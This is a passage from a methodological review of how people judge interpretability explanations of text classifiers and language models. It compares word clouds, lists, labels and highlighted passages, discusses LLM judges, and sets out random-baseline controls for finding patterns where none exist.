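The intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the codebook vectors did better, because both methods were tested on the same 19 sentences and some sentences may be hard with any cloud. A better analysis would calculate the difference between the two methods' shares of correct guesses for each sentence, then test the 19 differences. Garg and colleagues do not publish these shares. As a simplified example, if all 14 annotators gave the same answer to every cloud, they might have been right on 15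 sentences with the codebook vectors and on 10 with clustering. The codebook vectors could then have been better on five sentences and worse on none. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 6%. If the codebook vectors were instead better on seven sentences and worse on two, the probability would be about 18%. The advantage is therefore plausible, but 19 sentences are too few to be confident about it.

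Garg and colleagues defend the small sample by citing the high kappa, the risk of tiring the annotators, and the original study of the clustering method, which used 50 sentences and four annotators. But a high kappa also means that the fourteenth annotator added almost no information to the first's judgments. The earlier study had only 200 judgments, but with the same correlation they would be equivalent to about 56 independent ones. Garg and colleagues could also have covered more sentences without tiring the annotators more, since the 14 annotators could have judged 19 sentences each without all judging the same 19.

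The high agreement also implies that most of the wrong guesses fell on about four sentences, where nearly everyone chose the wrong class. If annotators gave both answers about equally often, a kappa of 0.864 means that pairs of them agreed about 93% of the time. If the 22% of guesses that were wrong had been spread evenly, about three people would have been wrong on each sentence and pairs would have agreed only about 64% of the time. Separate confidence ratings for the sentences most people got wrong would show whether people were also confident when the cloud misled them.

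### Predictions that were wrong

Garg and colleagues also take the 78% as evidence that the clouds reflect the model's internal logic and not only the surface sentiment. They argue that because the sample includes misclassified sentences, people could recover the model's prediction even when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy cannot show this. If the model misclassified nine of the 19 sentences and annotators were always right on the other ten, they would need to be right on only 54% of the misclassified ones to reach 78% overall. If the model misclassified ten, they would need to be right on 59% of them. (This calculation is not in the study either.) These are minimums, and the true rate could be much higher, but the published result is compatible with people doing little better than chance when the model was wrong. The appendix shows an example cloud for each of the four kinds of prediction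 but does not give the matching rate for each.

The result does count against the simplest alternative, that the clouds conveyed only each sentence's true sentiment. In that case, annotators would have been wrong about the model's prediction on nearly every misclassified sentence and matched the model only about half the time.

The way Garg and colleagues chose the clouds may explain part of the 78%. They built each cloud around the word that contributed most to the class the model *predicted*. One review praised an actor for a "decent imitation of Brando's godfather", but the model wrongly classified it as negative. The cloud contained "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped", which fits that prediction. If Garg and colleagues had used the word that contributed most to "positive", they might have drawn a cloud around "decent" instead, and annotators would probably have guessed "positive".

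This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction, but it puts part of the answer in the cloud. Testing a group that saw only the most important word, such as "superb", would show how much the rest of the cloud added. This problem affects the comparison between the two methods less if both clouds started from the same word, as in the team's tests of faithfulness.

Another useful baseline, which needs no annotators, could be a program that guesses each prediction from the class that is more common for the codebook vector. For RoBERTa on film reviews, an average of 69.1% of the words that shared a vector came from reviews of the same class. If the program did as well as people, the word cloud would have conveyed about as much as that single label.

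Annotators also never had to say what the words had in common. They could guess "negative" from "fake" and "ripped" without noticing that most of the words in the cloud were about imitation. But that shared theme matters more than the class here, because it shows why the model went wrong. The model treated praise for a good impersonation as a complaint about unoriginality.

### The language models' ratings

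Garg and colleagues offer their language-model judges as a remedy for the small human sample. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) rated the methods on 100 samples from several combinations of classifier and dataset. The judges received the sentence, the classifier's prediction and each method's words or example sentences, and rated how well those words or examples supported the prediction as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3).

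| Method | Mean rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook, across two layers | 1.890 | 66.7% |
| Codebook, one layer | 1.823 | 44.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, across two layers | 1.800 | 44.4% |
| Clustering | 1.675 | 44.4% |

The 66.7% is a win rate and is easy to misread. For each combination of model and dataset, Garg and colleagues compared a method's average rating with each rival's. A lead of 0.01 counts as a win just as a lead of 1 does, and beating one rival counts even if another did better. With three rivals and at most twelve combinations, the percentage is based on at most 36 comparisons. The mean ratings are much closer together than the win rates, and even the best is below "fair", although the instructions asked the judges to be flexible.

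The language models used as judges often disagreed with one another. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings of the methods), was 0.900 for toxic comments but 0.475 for film reviews and 0.225 for news. The models therefore give only weak support on film reviews, the dataset that people judged. Their task was also easier, because they were given the prediction and only had to say whether the words made it plausible, whereas people had to work out the prediction from the cloud.

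The method's headline results come from two versions of it, so they don't show that one codebook was best on every test. Garg and colleagues started the codebook from groups of nearby vectors for the faithfulness tests, and from groups of vectors that pointed in similar directions for the language-model judges. The first version did better on faithfulness in most combinations, and the second did slightly better with the judges.

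### Newer designs

Recent studies have improved the questions they put to participants but have moved away from word clouds. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people on the research platform Prolific looked at text examples with highlighted passages. They had to pick which of four examples did not belong to a concept. They also rated from 1 to 5 whether the passages had a consistent meaning and, separately, whether the concept was relevant to the task. Another 24 people took part in a test of whether explanations help someone predict a model's output.

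Separate ratings for consistency and relevance would have helped in the debugging experiments. The cloud "love my" has a clear meaning but is irrelevant to sorting products into categories, while a cloud of unrelated phrases may have no clear meaning. Workers would answer "it could be either" or "none" to both, so the engineer couldn't tell from their answers whether a cloud was irrelevant or had no clear meaning.

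The human study in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* used lists of words for 100 sampled concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of the model's taxonomy and ten from the rest. A typical concept had three annotators. The study collected 303 responses, not many more than the 266 in the film study, but it covered over five times as many different sets of words.

In a second round, eight people rated five possible names for each of 34 lists. One name came from a language model and two came from annotators in the first round. The other two were wrong names taken from similar concepts, so a vague label could not do well just by being roughly on the right subject. The names appeared in random order without their sources, and nobody rated a name they had written.

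The same approach could help with clouds like the one for "his surgical expertise". Workers could rate "surgery", "men" and "men who are surgeons" as separate descriptions of the phrases, so they would no longer have to ignore one category to report the other. Someone would still have to think of including "men" as a description.

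## Word clouds compared with lists, labels and highlighted text

The crowd workers who debugged classifiers saw every feature as a word cloud, so we can't tell from their votes whether a plain list of the same phrases would have worked as well, or whether a few highlighted reviews would have worked better. Researchers have compared formats more directly for topic models, where readers also get an unnamed group of words and have to name it.

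### The same topics in four formats

Smith, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Representations for Topic Understanding*, took 50 topics from a topic model of 7,156 *New York Times* articles. They showed 5, 10 or 20 words from each topic as a list, a list with bars for the words' probabilities, a word cloud or a network graph. In the network graph, each word has a circle whose size shows its probability, and lines join words that often occur together (Alokaili, 2021, *Representing Automatically Generated Topics*).

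In the first phase, 589 people wrote labels for the topics. In the second, other people chose which of these labels, and others written by software, best described each topic's documents.

All four formats led to labels of similar quality. The main difference was that people understood a topic quickly from a simple display such as a list or a cloud, and took longer with the network graph. But the graph showed phrases that the simpler formats obscured. If "court" is second in a list and "supreme" is ninth, a reader may not connect them, whereas a line between them makes the connection obvious.

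This agrees with the earlier experiment by Alexander and Gleicher, in which people named topics equally well from clouds and lists. For an engineer naming one group of words, the choice seems to matter little. The graph's advantage would be small for feature 17, whose cloud already contains phrases. It could be larger for BERT's concept clusters, which consist of single tokens, but the engineer would have to check the texts to see which tokens occur together.

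### Checking labels against documents

The second phase makes this a stronger test than asking people whether a label sounds right. Suppose a topic's leading words are "players", "owners", "season", "strike" and "union", and someone labels it "baseball". Another person who sees only those words will probably accept the label. Someone who reads the articles may find that they are about a pay dispute, and that the match reports belong to another topic. That person would then prefer "labour disputes in sport".

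A rater who sees only the words has the same evidence as the person who wrote the label, so the rater can make the same mistake. The documents would give both of them more evidence.

The engineer could run a similar test on feature 17. She would collect reviews in which the feature has a high value, preferably ones she did not use to make the cloud, and ask people which label fits them best. If many of the reviews begin "I wanted to love my meal here", raters would notice that "affection" is a poor description. She should also mix in some reviews with a low value and ask people to pick out the ones that match the label. Otherwise a label such as "opinions about restaurants" would do well even though it fits every review in the collection.

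However, choosing the best label is a relative judgment, so the four formats would still have come out about equal if all of them had produced mediocre labels.

### Matching words to a text

Alokaili found a plain list more useful than a word cloud, which seems to contradict this result. The difference probably comes from the task. Her Mechanical Turk participants read a document and picked the topic most closely associated with it from several candidates. She tested both formats with 5, 10 and 20 words and measured how often participants chose correctly.

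Someone labelling a single cloud can read its words in any order and stop when a category comes to mind, but matching a document to several clouds requires comparing them, and the reader may want to check each one for a particular word. A scattered layout makes this harder because the most important word is in a different place each time. Alokaili notes that word clouds are difficult to compare and can be overwhelming. She describes "word storms", sets of clouds that keep a shared word in roughly the same position and colour, which should make comparison easier.

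Accuracy in choosing between similar topics can also reveal differences that ratings of labels don't show. A person who misses part of a topic can still write an acceptable label, since "sport" and "baseball" both describe an article about baseball. In the matching task, the same person may choose the wrong one of two sports topics and score zero. Accuracy depends on the topic model, which determines the "correct" topic for each document, but this should affect lists and clouds about equally.

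Both results can be true for feature 17. A cloud is good enough if annotators only have to name what its phrases have in common, but if they have to read a review and decide which of thirty features it activates, lists are the better choice.

### Shorter formats in a search task

A phrase or a picture might be quicker to take in than a list of ten words. Aletras, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Topic Representations for Exploring Document Collections*, tested this with a topic model of 100,000 Reuters news stories. The model had 100 topics, and they removed 16 that were hard to interpret. They represented each of the remaining 84 by its ten most probable words, a short phrase or a picture. They did not test word clouds. Software chose the phrases, mostly from the titles of Wikipedia articles. For example, the phrase for a topic containing "report", "investigation", "intelligence",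 "alleged" and "fbi" was "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

Fifteen researchers and graduate students with a background in computer science had three minutes per subject to search for stories on 20 subjects, such as religion or the weather. They first chose the topics that looked relevant and then picked relevant stories from those topics.

In a separate test, 66 crowd workers saw a document with four topics and rated how well each topic fitted. One was the document's own topic, and the other three were random topics with a low probability for that document under the model. The last row of the table shows how often the document's own topic got the highest rating.

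| | Ten words | Phrase | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories retrieved | 1,086 | 1,264 | 1,115 |
| Average share that were relevant | 59% | 53% | 56% |
| Relevant stories retrieved (own estimate) | about 720 | about 720 | about 730 |
| Correct topic rated highest | 92% | 83% | 67% |

Aletras and colleagues conclude that phrases are easier to interpret than lists, because people retrieved 178 more stories with phrases. But the third row suggests that the number of relevant stories did not increase. I estimated that number by multiplying the stories retrieved for each subject by the share that were relevant, then adding up the results. The estimate is approximate because the published shares are averages over people.

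Each person also saw a randomly chosen format for each subject, so some of the difference in the totals may come from how often each format appeared.

A short phrase used as a label can mislead people. For arts, culture and entertainment, people retrieved 70 stories using phrases, of which 4% were relevant, and 45 using lists, of which 44% were relevant. A bad phrase can lead everyone to choose the wrong topic, but someone reading a list of ten words can see that most of them have nothing to do with the arts.

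The phrases averaged 2.7 words and did well in the rating test for their length. Aletras and colleagues point out that some of the errors came from the labels rather than the format, and they expected better labelling software to close the gap with lists. Pictures did worst, and the workers agreed much less about them. In a questionnaire, the searchers rated the formats almost equally useful, from 4.00 to 4.33 out of 7, so their opinions barely reflected these differences.

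### A cloud that users liked

The most favourable result for clouds comes from *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, a study of film recommendations. Gedikli, Ge and Jannach asked 19 people to guess how much they would like each recommended film from an explanation of the recommendation, without seeing the title. Each film appeared with three explanations, in random order. One was a table of 20 keywords with numbers for their importance. Another was a cloud of tags that users of a film website had given the film, with more common tags shown larger. The third was the same kind of cloud with the tags in blue or red, depending on whether the person was likely to enjoy that aspect of the film.

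Participants then read about the films, this time with the titles, and rated them again. If the explanation was good, the two ratings should agree.

| | Keyword table | Tag cloud | Coloured tag cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to give a rating | 30.7 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the format (0.5 to 5) | 1.87 | 3.74 | 3.87 |
| Average of first rating minus second | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
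| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Both clouds did significantly better than the table on time, satisfaction and the average difference between ratings. The two clouds did not differ significantly from each other.

However, the clouds used tags that people had chosen to describe films, while the table used keywords that software had extracted from descriptions and reviews. Viewers can learn a lot from tags such as "Quentin Tarantino" or "violence". People using the table also had to read a number next to each word. A plain list of the same tags would have shown how much the cloud format contributed. Gedikli and colleagues planned to test content and visual form separately.

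The study also shows that satisfaction has little to do with faithfulness. The recommender chose films using the ratings of people with similar tastes, but the size of each tag in the uncoloured cloud depended on how many people had applied it. The cloud would therefore have been identical if the recommender had picked the film at random. People still preferred this cloud by a wide margin to a table that took their own tastes into account. That is fine if the aim is to help someone choose a film, which is what Gedikli and colleagues measured. But an engineer who wants to know what feature 17 does might be just as satisfied with such a cloud while learning nothing from it.

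### Highlighted words and rules for a classifier

People's preferences were an equally poor guide in a study of text classifiers. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on film reviews and showed 42 people four kinds of explanation. The classifier was right 86% of the time.

LIME explains a single prediction. It removes words from the review at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model that gives each word a score. An interface can then highlight the important words in the text. Another method, Anchors, looks for a short rule made up of a few words whose presence is nearly enough to determine the prediction, whatever else the review contains.

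The other two explanations cover the classifier as a whole. One is a logistic regression trained to reproduce the classifier's predictions. Its weights show which words count for each class, which makes it the closest of the four to a word cloud for a class. The other is a decision tree, also trained to reproduce the predictions, which produces rules of the form "if the review contains these words, choose negative".

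Cesarini and colleagues had participants read eight reviews, some with an explanation and some without, and decide whether each was positive or negative. They treated an explanation as useful if it made people faster. They also asked how satisfied participants were with each explanation and which one they trusted most.

| Explanation | Effect on response time | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who trusted it most (of 39) |
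|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (words for the whole classifier) | Mostly slower | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree (rules for the whole classifier) | Faster | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors (rule for similar reviews) | Faster, the most useful overall | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME (words for one review) | Mixed | 2.55 | 2 |

The explanation that people trusted most tended to slow them down, and the one that helped them most was only one person's top choice. People often explained their choices by mentioning words that made sense for a film review. One wrote that the words were "really related to the movie". This is a reason to find an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses those words.

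In this case the trust was largely deserved, since the logistic regression agreed with the classifier on at least 99% of reviews. The decision tree agreed on 76 to 88%, depending on how many words it could use. But the participants did not see these figures, and would presumably have trusted an equally sensible list of words from a model that imitated the classifier poorly. People are likely to trust word clouds for a whole class in the same way if the words look sensible.

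Response time is also a questionable measure of usefulness. People judged the review rather than predicting the classifier's output, so they could become faster by copying the hint even when it was wrong. This was particularly easy with the decision tree's rules because they ended with the answer. The results include response times but not accuracy.

When Anchors could use the 10,000 most common words, its rules averaged 1.4 words, and the average rule applied to only 7% of reviews. A word cloud of the same classifier would summarise all the reviews, but it would not show when a word is enough to decide the outcome.

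### Clouds and highlighted passages

Cesarini and colleagues did not test word clouds, and neither did the 2025 study in which people judged concepts from highlighted passages or Qu and colleagues' study of puzzling words such as "fit". None of this evidence directly compares a word cloud with highlighted text for the same classifier, so any claim that one is better must rest on indirect arguments.

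The best argument for highlighted passages is still that they keep the context a word cloud removes. Qu and colleagues provide some support for this, since their example reviews helped people describe when someone would use a puzzling word.

However, examples take much longer to read. Qu and colleagues offered up to 50 reviews for one word. If each review has 100 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading all 50 would take 20 minutes. Felix and colleagues gave people ten seconds to read 24 words. People would read only a few of the reviews, so the choice of reviews matters a great deal.

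If the engineer shows only the reviews with the highest values for feature 17, the highlights can miss "free parking" just as the cloud can. She can avoid this by also including reviews with middling values and values near zero. A reader would then see both kinds of phrase and could check that the feature stays low when it should.

A direct experiment would not be difficult. One group could see a cloud for each feature, another the same phrases as a list, and a third a handful of reviews with the phrases highlighted. Each group would then guess whether the feature is high or low for a new review. All three would get the same amount of time to study the material, because otherwise the group with the reviews might do better just by reading for longer.

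### Labels written by language models

Today the main alternative to a word cloud is a label written by a language model. The engineer gives the model the phrases from feature 17, it returns "expressions of affection", and readers see only that label.

A label is much faster to read than fifty phrases, and an engineer can search thousands of labels for "parking" or "gender". A label can also supply a word that none of the phrases contains. Smith and colleagues noticed that people often did this when they labelled topics, using phrases and hypernyms (more general words, such as "fruit" for "apple" and "peach"). The automatic labels in that study were worse than the ones people wrote.

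A label also gives readers a claim they can test. If feature 17 responds to expressions of affection, it should have a high value for "I adore this place". Readers can't test a cloud this way until they have decided what its words have in common.

But the label doesn't show how well it fits the phrases. Suppose the cloud contains 30 phrases about affection and 20 about parking. The language model might write "affection", which leaves out the 20 parking phrases, or "positive experiences", which covers everything but doesn't show that there are two groups. Someone reading the phrases could notice the parking immediately. The engineer could reduce this problem by printing how many phrases fit, as in "affection (30 of 50)", and keeping the phrases one click away.

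The machine-written names that people rated in the 2026 study by Madsen and colleagues were labels of this kind. They came from Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts that the team built to train a language model with readable internal concepts. For each concept they made a list of "lifted words", ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

P(w | c) is how common the word w is in passages with the concept c, and P(w) is how common it is in all passages. Lift is P(w | c) divided by P(w). If "fracture" makes up 1% of the words in passages about bone injuries and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 100. If "patient" makes up 2% of the words in those passages and 0.5% of all words, its lift is only 4, so it ranks lower than "fracture" even though it occurs twice as often in the bone injury passages. A filter removes very rare words, which could otherwise reach a high lift by chance.

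The table shows how well each kind of name fitted its list, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Name | Average fit | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Written by a person who saw the list | 3.50 | 402 |
| Wrong name, from a concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| Wrong name, from a nearby concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

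The language model's names got a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for names written by people. The probability that a name from the model outscored one from a person was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). The interval allows for correlated ratings of the same concept, so a few easy lists are unlikely to explain the advantage.

This reverses the result from 2017, probably mainly because language models are now much better. But the two tests used different standards. Smith and colleagues had people compare labels with documents, while Madsen and colleagues had them compare names with the list of words. A name can summarise a list well and still describe the passages badly, as "baseball" did in the pay dispute example.

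The people who wrote names also had less information, since they saw only the lifted words, whereas the language model had named groups of descriptive tags taken from the passages. Those tags may have given the model more information about the passages, so it could have kept its lead in a test against documents.

In another part of their work, Madsen and colleagues checked concepts against passages, mostly using a language model as the judge, though people rated a sample of 50 passages. The average rating across 12.2 million pairs of a concept and a passage was 3.50 out of 5. When a trained program assigned the concepts to new passages, the average fell to 2.94, slightly below the score for "moderately present". These ratings measure whether a concept suits a passage at all, but not whether people would have preferred a different name for it.

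Wrong names borrowed from a concept with a similar label scored 2.72, not far below the middle of the scale. The ratings varied widely (standard deviation 1.30), so some people must have found these names a fairly good fit, even though better ones were on the same screen. People would probably accept a slightly wrong label more often if they saw it alone. For example, "complaints about delivery" and "complaints about damaged goods" might seem to fit a list with "box", "arrived" and "refund" equally well, but they would lead an engineer to expect different behaviour from the classifier.

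### Which format for which task

The table lists the format with the best support for each task. Where nobody measured the time, the entry is a judgment based on how much there is to read.

| Task | Format | Evidence | Time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name what one set of words shares | List or cloud | Smith and colleagues: labels of similar quality | Quick; network graphs take longer | Missing phrases whose words are far apart |
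| Match a text to one of several sets of words | List | Alokaili: more useful than a cloud | Grows with the number of sets | Choosing a similar but wrong set |
| Survey many sets of words | Short label | Aletras and colleagues: more stories retrieved, but a smaller share relevant | Very quick | Following a bad label to the wrong texts |
| Decide whether a film is appealing | Tag cloud | Gedikli and colleagues: better than a keyword table, but with different words | 11 to 14 seconds, against 31 for the table | Taking the tags for the recommender's reasons |
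| Classify a review with a hint | Short rule | Cesarini and colleagues: faster answers, accuracy unknown | Less than without a hint | Copying a wrong hint |
| See how a feature responds in context | Highlighted passages | Indirect; no comparison with clouds | Minutes for more than a few texts | Generalising from unusual examples |
| Name a set of words for other readers | Label from a language model, with the words | Madsen and colleagues: a better fit than people's names | Very quick to read | Accepting a related but wrong name |

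## How people find categories in random words, and how to control for it

Annotators can find a category in a list, a cloud or a set of highlighted texts even when the words were chosen at random. An engineer needs to know how often this happens before using their answers as evidence about a classifier.

### Choosing the category after seeing the words

Suppose a vocabulary has 200 categories that a reader would recognise, such as birds, colours or words of affection, and each covers 2% of the words. A computer draws 20 words at random. If the reader has to name one category in advance, the probability that at least three of the words belong to it is

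Σ C(20, x) × 0.02^x × 0.98^(20 − x), for x from 3 to 20

which is about 0.7%. But someone reading a word cloud sees the words first and then chooses whichever category fits. If the categories are independent, the probability that at least one of the 200 holds three or more of the words is

1 − (1 − 0.0071)^200

or about 76%. The table repeats the calculation for stricter readers.

| Words that must fit | One category named in advance | Any of 200 categories |
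|---|---|---|
| 3 or more of 20 | 0.7% | 76% |
| 4 or more of 20 | 0.06% | 11% |
| 5 or more of 20 | 0.004% | 0.8% |

Readers will find a category in most random clouds if they require only three words to fit it, but almost never if they require five. Larger clouds need a higher threshold, because among 50 random words, at least five fall into the same category 47% of the time.

The true probability is lower than 76% because real categories are not independent. "Birds" and "animals" share many words, so the same three random words may count for both. Broad categories raise the probability. If the vocabulary also has 20 categories that each cover 10% of the words, at least one of them will contain five or more of the 20 random words about 59% of the time.

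Readers can also find a category because the texts share a topic. If 40% of the content words in a collection of film reviews have to do with films, 20 random words will include about eight of them, and most readers will say "films". That answer describes the words correctly, but it doesn't show what the classifier learned, because random words would lead to the same answer whatever it had learned. "Eating out" would be uninformative for feature 17 for the same reason.

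### What makes three words seem to belong together

Psychologists have studied a small version of the annotators' task. In a test Bowers and colleagues introduced in 1990, people see three words and judge whether a fourth word links them. "Silk", "cream" and "even" all go with "smooth", while "deck", "stool" and "pocket" have no such link. People can tell linked triads from unlinked ones better than chance, even when they can't find the linking word. So an annotator who says "these belong together, but I don't know why" may be right.

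However, people were also more likely to call a triad coherent if they processed it quickly, whether or not a linking word existed. This could favour clouds of short, familiar words, which is one reason to compare a model's cloud with random words that are equally common.

Words from the same situation, such as "waiter" and "bill", also seem to belong together, even though they don't share a category the way "chicken" and "sparrow" do. In three published datasets, these situational links predicted more than half of the variation in how coherent triads (sets of three words) seemed. When researchers varied situational links separately from whether the triad had a common link, the situational links drove people's judgments. Any handful of words from restaurant reviews will contain many such links, so annotators may well call a random cloud meaningful. The size of the effect could be quite different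 for clouds, which have more than three words.

### Patterns in BERT's favourite sentences

The clearest measurement with human judges comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which used sentences rather than words. BERT's final layer produces a list of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they called each position in the list a neuron. They picked neurons at random and collected the ten sentences with the highest value for each.

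They also collected the ten top sentences for random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 numbers with random weights, and sets of ten sentences chosen at random. Two members of the team recorded any property that at least three sentences in a set shared. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was random or came from the top of a ranking.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences that fitted the pattern |
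|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

Annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets if both had to find one, and in 52% if one annotator was enough. With only 29 random sets, the 14% is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 31%). Annotators also differed a lot in how many patterns they recorded. One recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another recorded 23 for 40 directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns come more from an annotator's imagination than from the sentences.

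The result for random directions is more surprising, but the patterns people found there can be real. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. This doesn't mean that the direction stands for that property, because the pattern can change with the collection of sentences. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from a Wikipedia collection began with dates, and those from novels fitted neither description. Across four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

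For feature 17, a comparison with random words could therefore show that annotators see affection in unrelated phrases, but not that the feature responds to something else in other texts.

### Random vectors in a study of word lists

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, had people look at lists of tokens, which are much closer to word clouds. They studied the feed-forward layers of two language models, GPT2 and a model trained on Wikipedia that they call WikiLM. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

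output = Σ m_i × v_i

Unlike the weights m_i, the vectors v_i do not depend on the text. Multiplying v_i by the model's table of token vectors gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly v_i raises or lowers its probability of being the next word. The 30 highest-scoring tokens are therefore words that v_i promotes, whereas the cloud for feature 17 shows phrases that the feature responds to.

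Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns among the 30 tokens. They had to ignore any pattern with fewer than four tokens, but that minimum is too low to rule out chance. In the invented vocabulary above, some category would hold four or more of 30 random words 44% of the time.

Geva and colleagues measured the chance level. They generated ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones and made lists from them in the same way.

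| | WikiLM, real vectors | WikiLM, random vectors | GPT2, real vectors | GPT2, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that fitted some pattern | 55.1% | 22.7% | 37% | 16% |
| Patterns per vector | 1.5 | about 0.5 | 1.1 | about 0.5 |

The real vectors clearly did better, but people still found a pattern that fitted between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens from random vectors, so the 55.1% would be misleading without this comparison.

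Some kinds of pattern are easier to find in random words than others. The students found no patterns of meaning or grammar in WikiLM's random lists, only names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. In GPT2, 24.9% of the tokens from real vectors fitted a pattern of meaning, compared with 4% from random vectors, a ratio of about six to one. For all patterns together, the ratio was little more than two to one. Counting every kind of shared property as a success may therefore obscure a study's best evidence, because the total includes categories that are easy to find by chance.

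Ten random vectors is a small sample. The lists they produced also differed from lists of random words, because the students saw tokens ranked using a trained table of token vectors, which places related words near each other. Some of the patterns in these lists may therefore have been real properties of the table. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary would probably have produced fewer patterns.

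### Language models as judges of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The language model Llama 3.1 then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, and the study used no human judges.

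To score an explanation, the team marked tokens that activated the feature in some example texts and tokens that did not in others. Llama then judged from the explanation alone which examples had the right tokens marked. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers every time it occurred.

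That control suggests why the random networks did so well. In the other versions, a word enters the network as the same numbers each time, so a feature can respond to one particular word even in an untrained network. An explanation such as "the word 'table'" is then simple and correct. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Word clouds for many of the random features would contain only one or a few words, so an engineer would immediately notice this difference, which the average score did not show.

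The result does not hold everywhere. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smaller Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite a study of one-layer language models in which such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Another study they cite found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from training, and they recommend comparing every such score with a random baseline.

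### Building the comparison clouds

A comparison cloud should differ from the real one only in the property the engineer wants to test. The table shows four options.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random cloud | Replace each word with a random one of similar frequency and the same part of speech from the same texts | The category comes from the subject of the texts or from the type of word |
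| Shuffled class labels | Reassign the labels of the training texts at random, retrain the classifier and draw its clouds | The method draws sensible clouds even when words have no connection to the classes |
| Untrained model | Give the same network random weights and draw its clouds | The category comes from the network's design or its word vectors, not from training |
| Mixed cluster | Join half the words of one cluster to half the words of an unrelated one | Annotators accept a category that fits only half the words |

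Matched random clouds are the easiest control to make because they need no new model. The replacement words have to pass the same filters as the originals. Otherwise a random cloud might contain "the" and "of", which the BERT team's filters removed, and would be easy to recognise. The random clouds also need the same layout and range of type sizes as the real ones.

But matching can go too far. If every word in the real cloud is a past-tense verb and the engineer replaces each with another past-tense verb, annotators may call both clouds meaningful for the same reason. Matching for grammar is right if she wants to know whether the words share anything beyond it. If grammar counts as a valid answer, as it did in the BERT study, she should match only for frequency, or the control will remove part of what she is trying to measure. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) notes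 that with charts, too, it can be hard to generate random data that match the real data in every feature except the one under test.

Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure, from training the network to drawing the clouds. Suppose the engineer shuffles the labels of 500 restaurant reviews and trains the network again. Some features will still respond strongly to certain phrases, because a network can memorise individual reviews. A single long review about sushi might fill a cloud with words about fish. If annotators name a category for these clouds as often as for the real ones, their success with the real ones doesn't show that the original network learned anything general about good and bad reviews. Shuffling is less informative for a model like BERT, because it learned most of its information about words in pretraining, which doesn't use the labels.

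For the convolutional networks in the debugging experiments, an untrained model would be a particularly useful control. In their fixed word vectors, "love" and "adore" are presumably close together, so a filter with random weights that responds to "love my" will tend to respond to "adore my" too. Its cloud could look much like that of feature 17, even though the filter was never trained on reviews. The engineer can randomise only the filters to check what they learned. To check what the word vectors contributed, the engineer can randomise those as well.

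Clouds that mix two clusters can reveal whether annotators ignore words that don't fit. An annotator who does so may reject a cloud of random words, in which nothing stands out, but accept one with ten phrases about affection and ten about parking. Annotators found about three quarters of neighbouring pairs of BERT clusters meaningful when combined, perhaps correctly, so the two halves should come from distant clusters.

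With any control, the same annotators should judge the real and comparison clouds in random order, without knowing which is which. If they see all the random clouds first, they may become stricter by the time they reach the real ones.

### The Rorschach and the line-up

Statisticians who study charts have formal procedures for the same problem. In 2009, Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed comparing a chart of the real data with charts of simulated data that contain no structure. In *Graphical inference for infovis* (2010), Wickham, Cook and colleagues developed two such procedures for information visualisation.

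In a procedure called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test, an administrator shows an analyst charts of random data and asks what she sees. In one example, nine histograms seem to show how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. All nine come from the same flat distribution, but it is easy to tell stories about them, for example that accuracy in one task peaks around 70%. The administrator may slip in a chart of the real data to keep the analyst alert. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) describes a similar exercise with maps, in which teachers shuffle the data among states. Students are often surprised by how clustered the random maps look.

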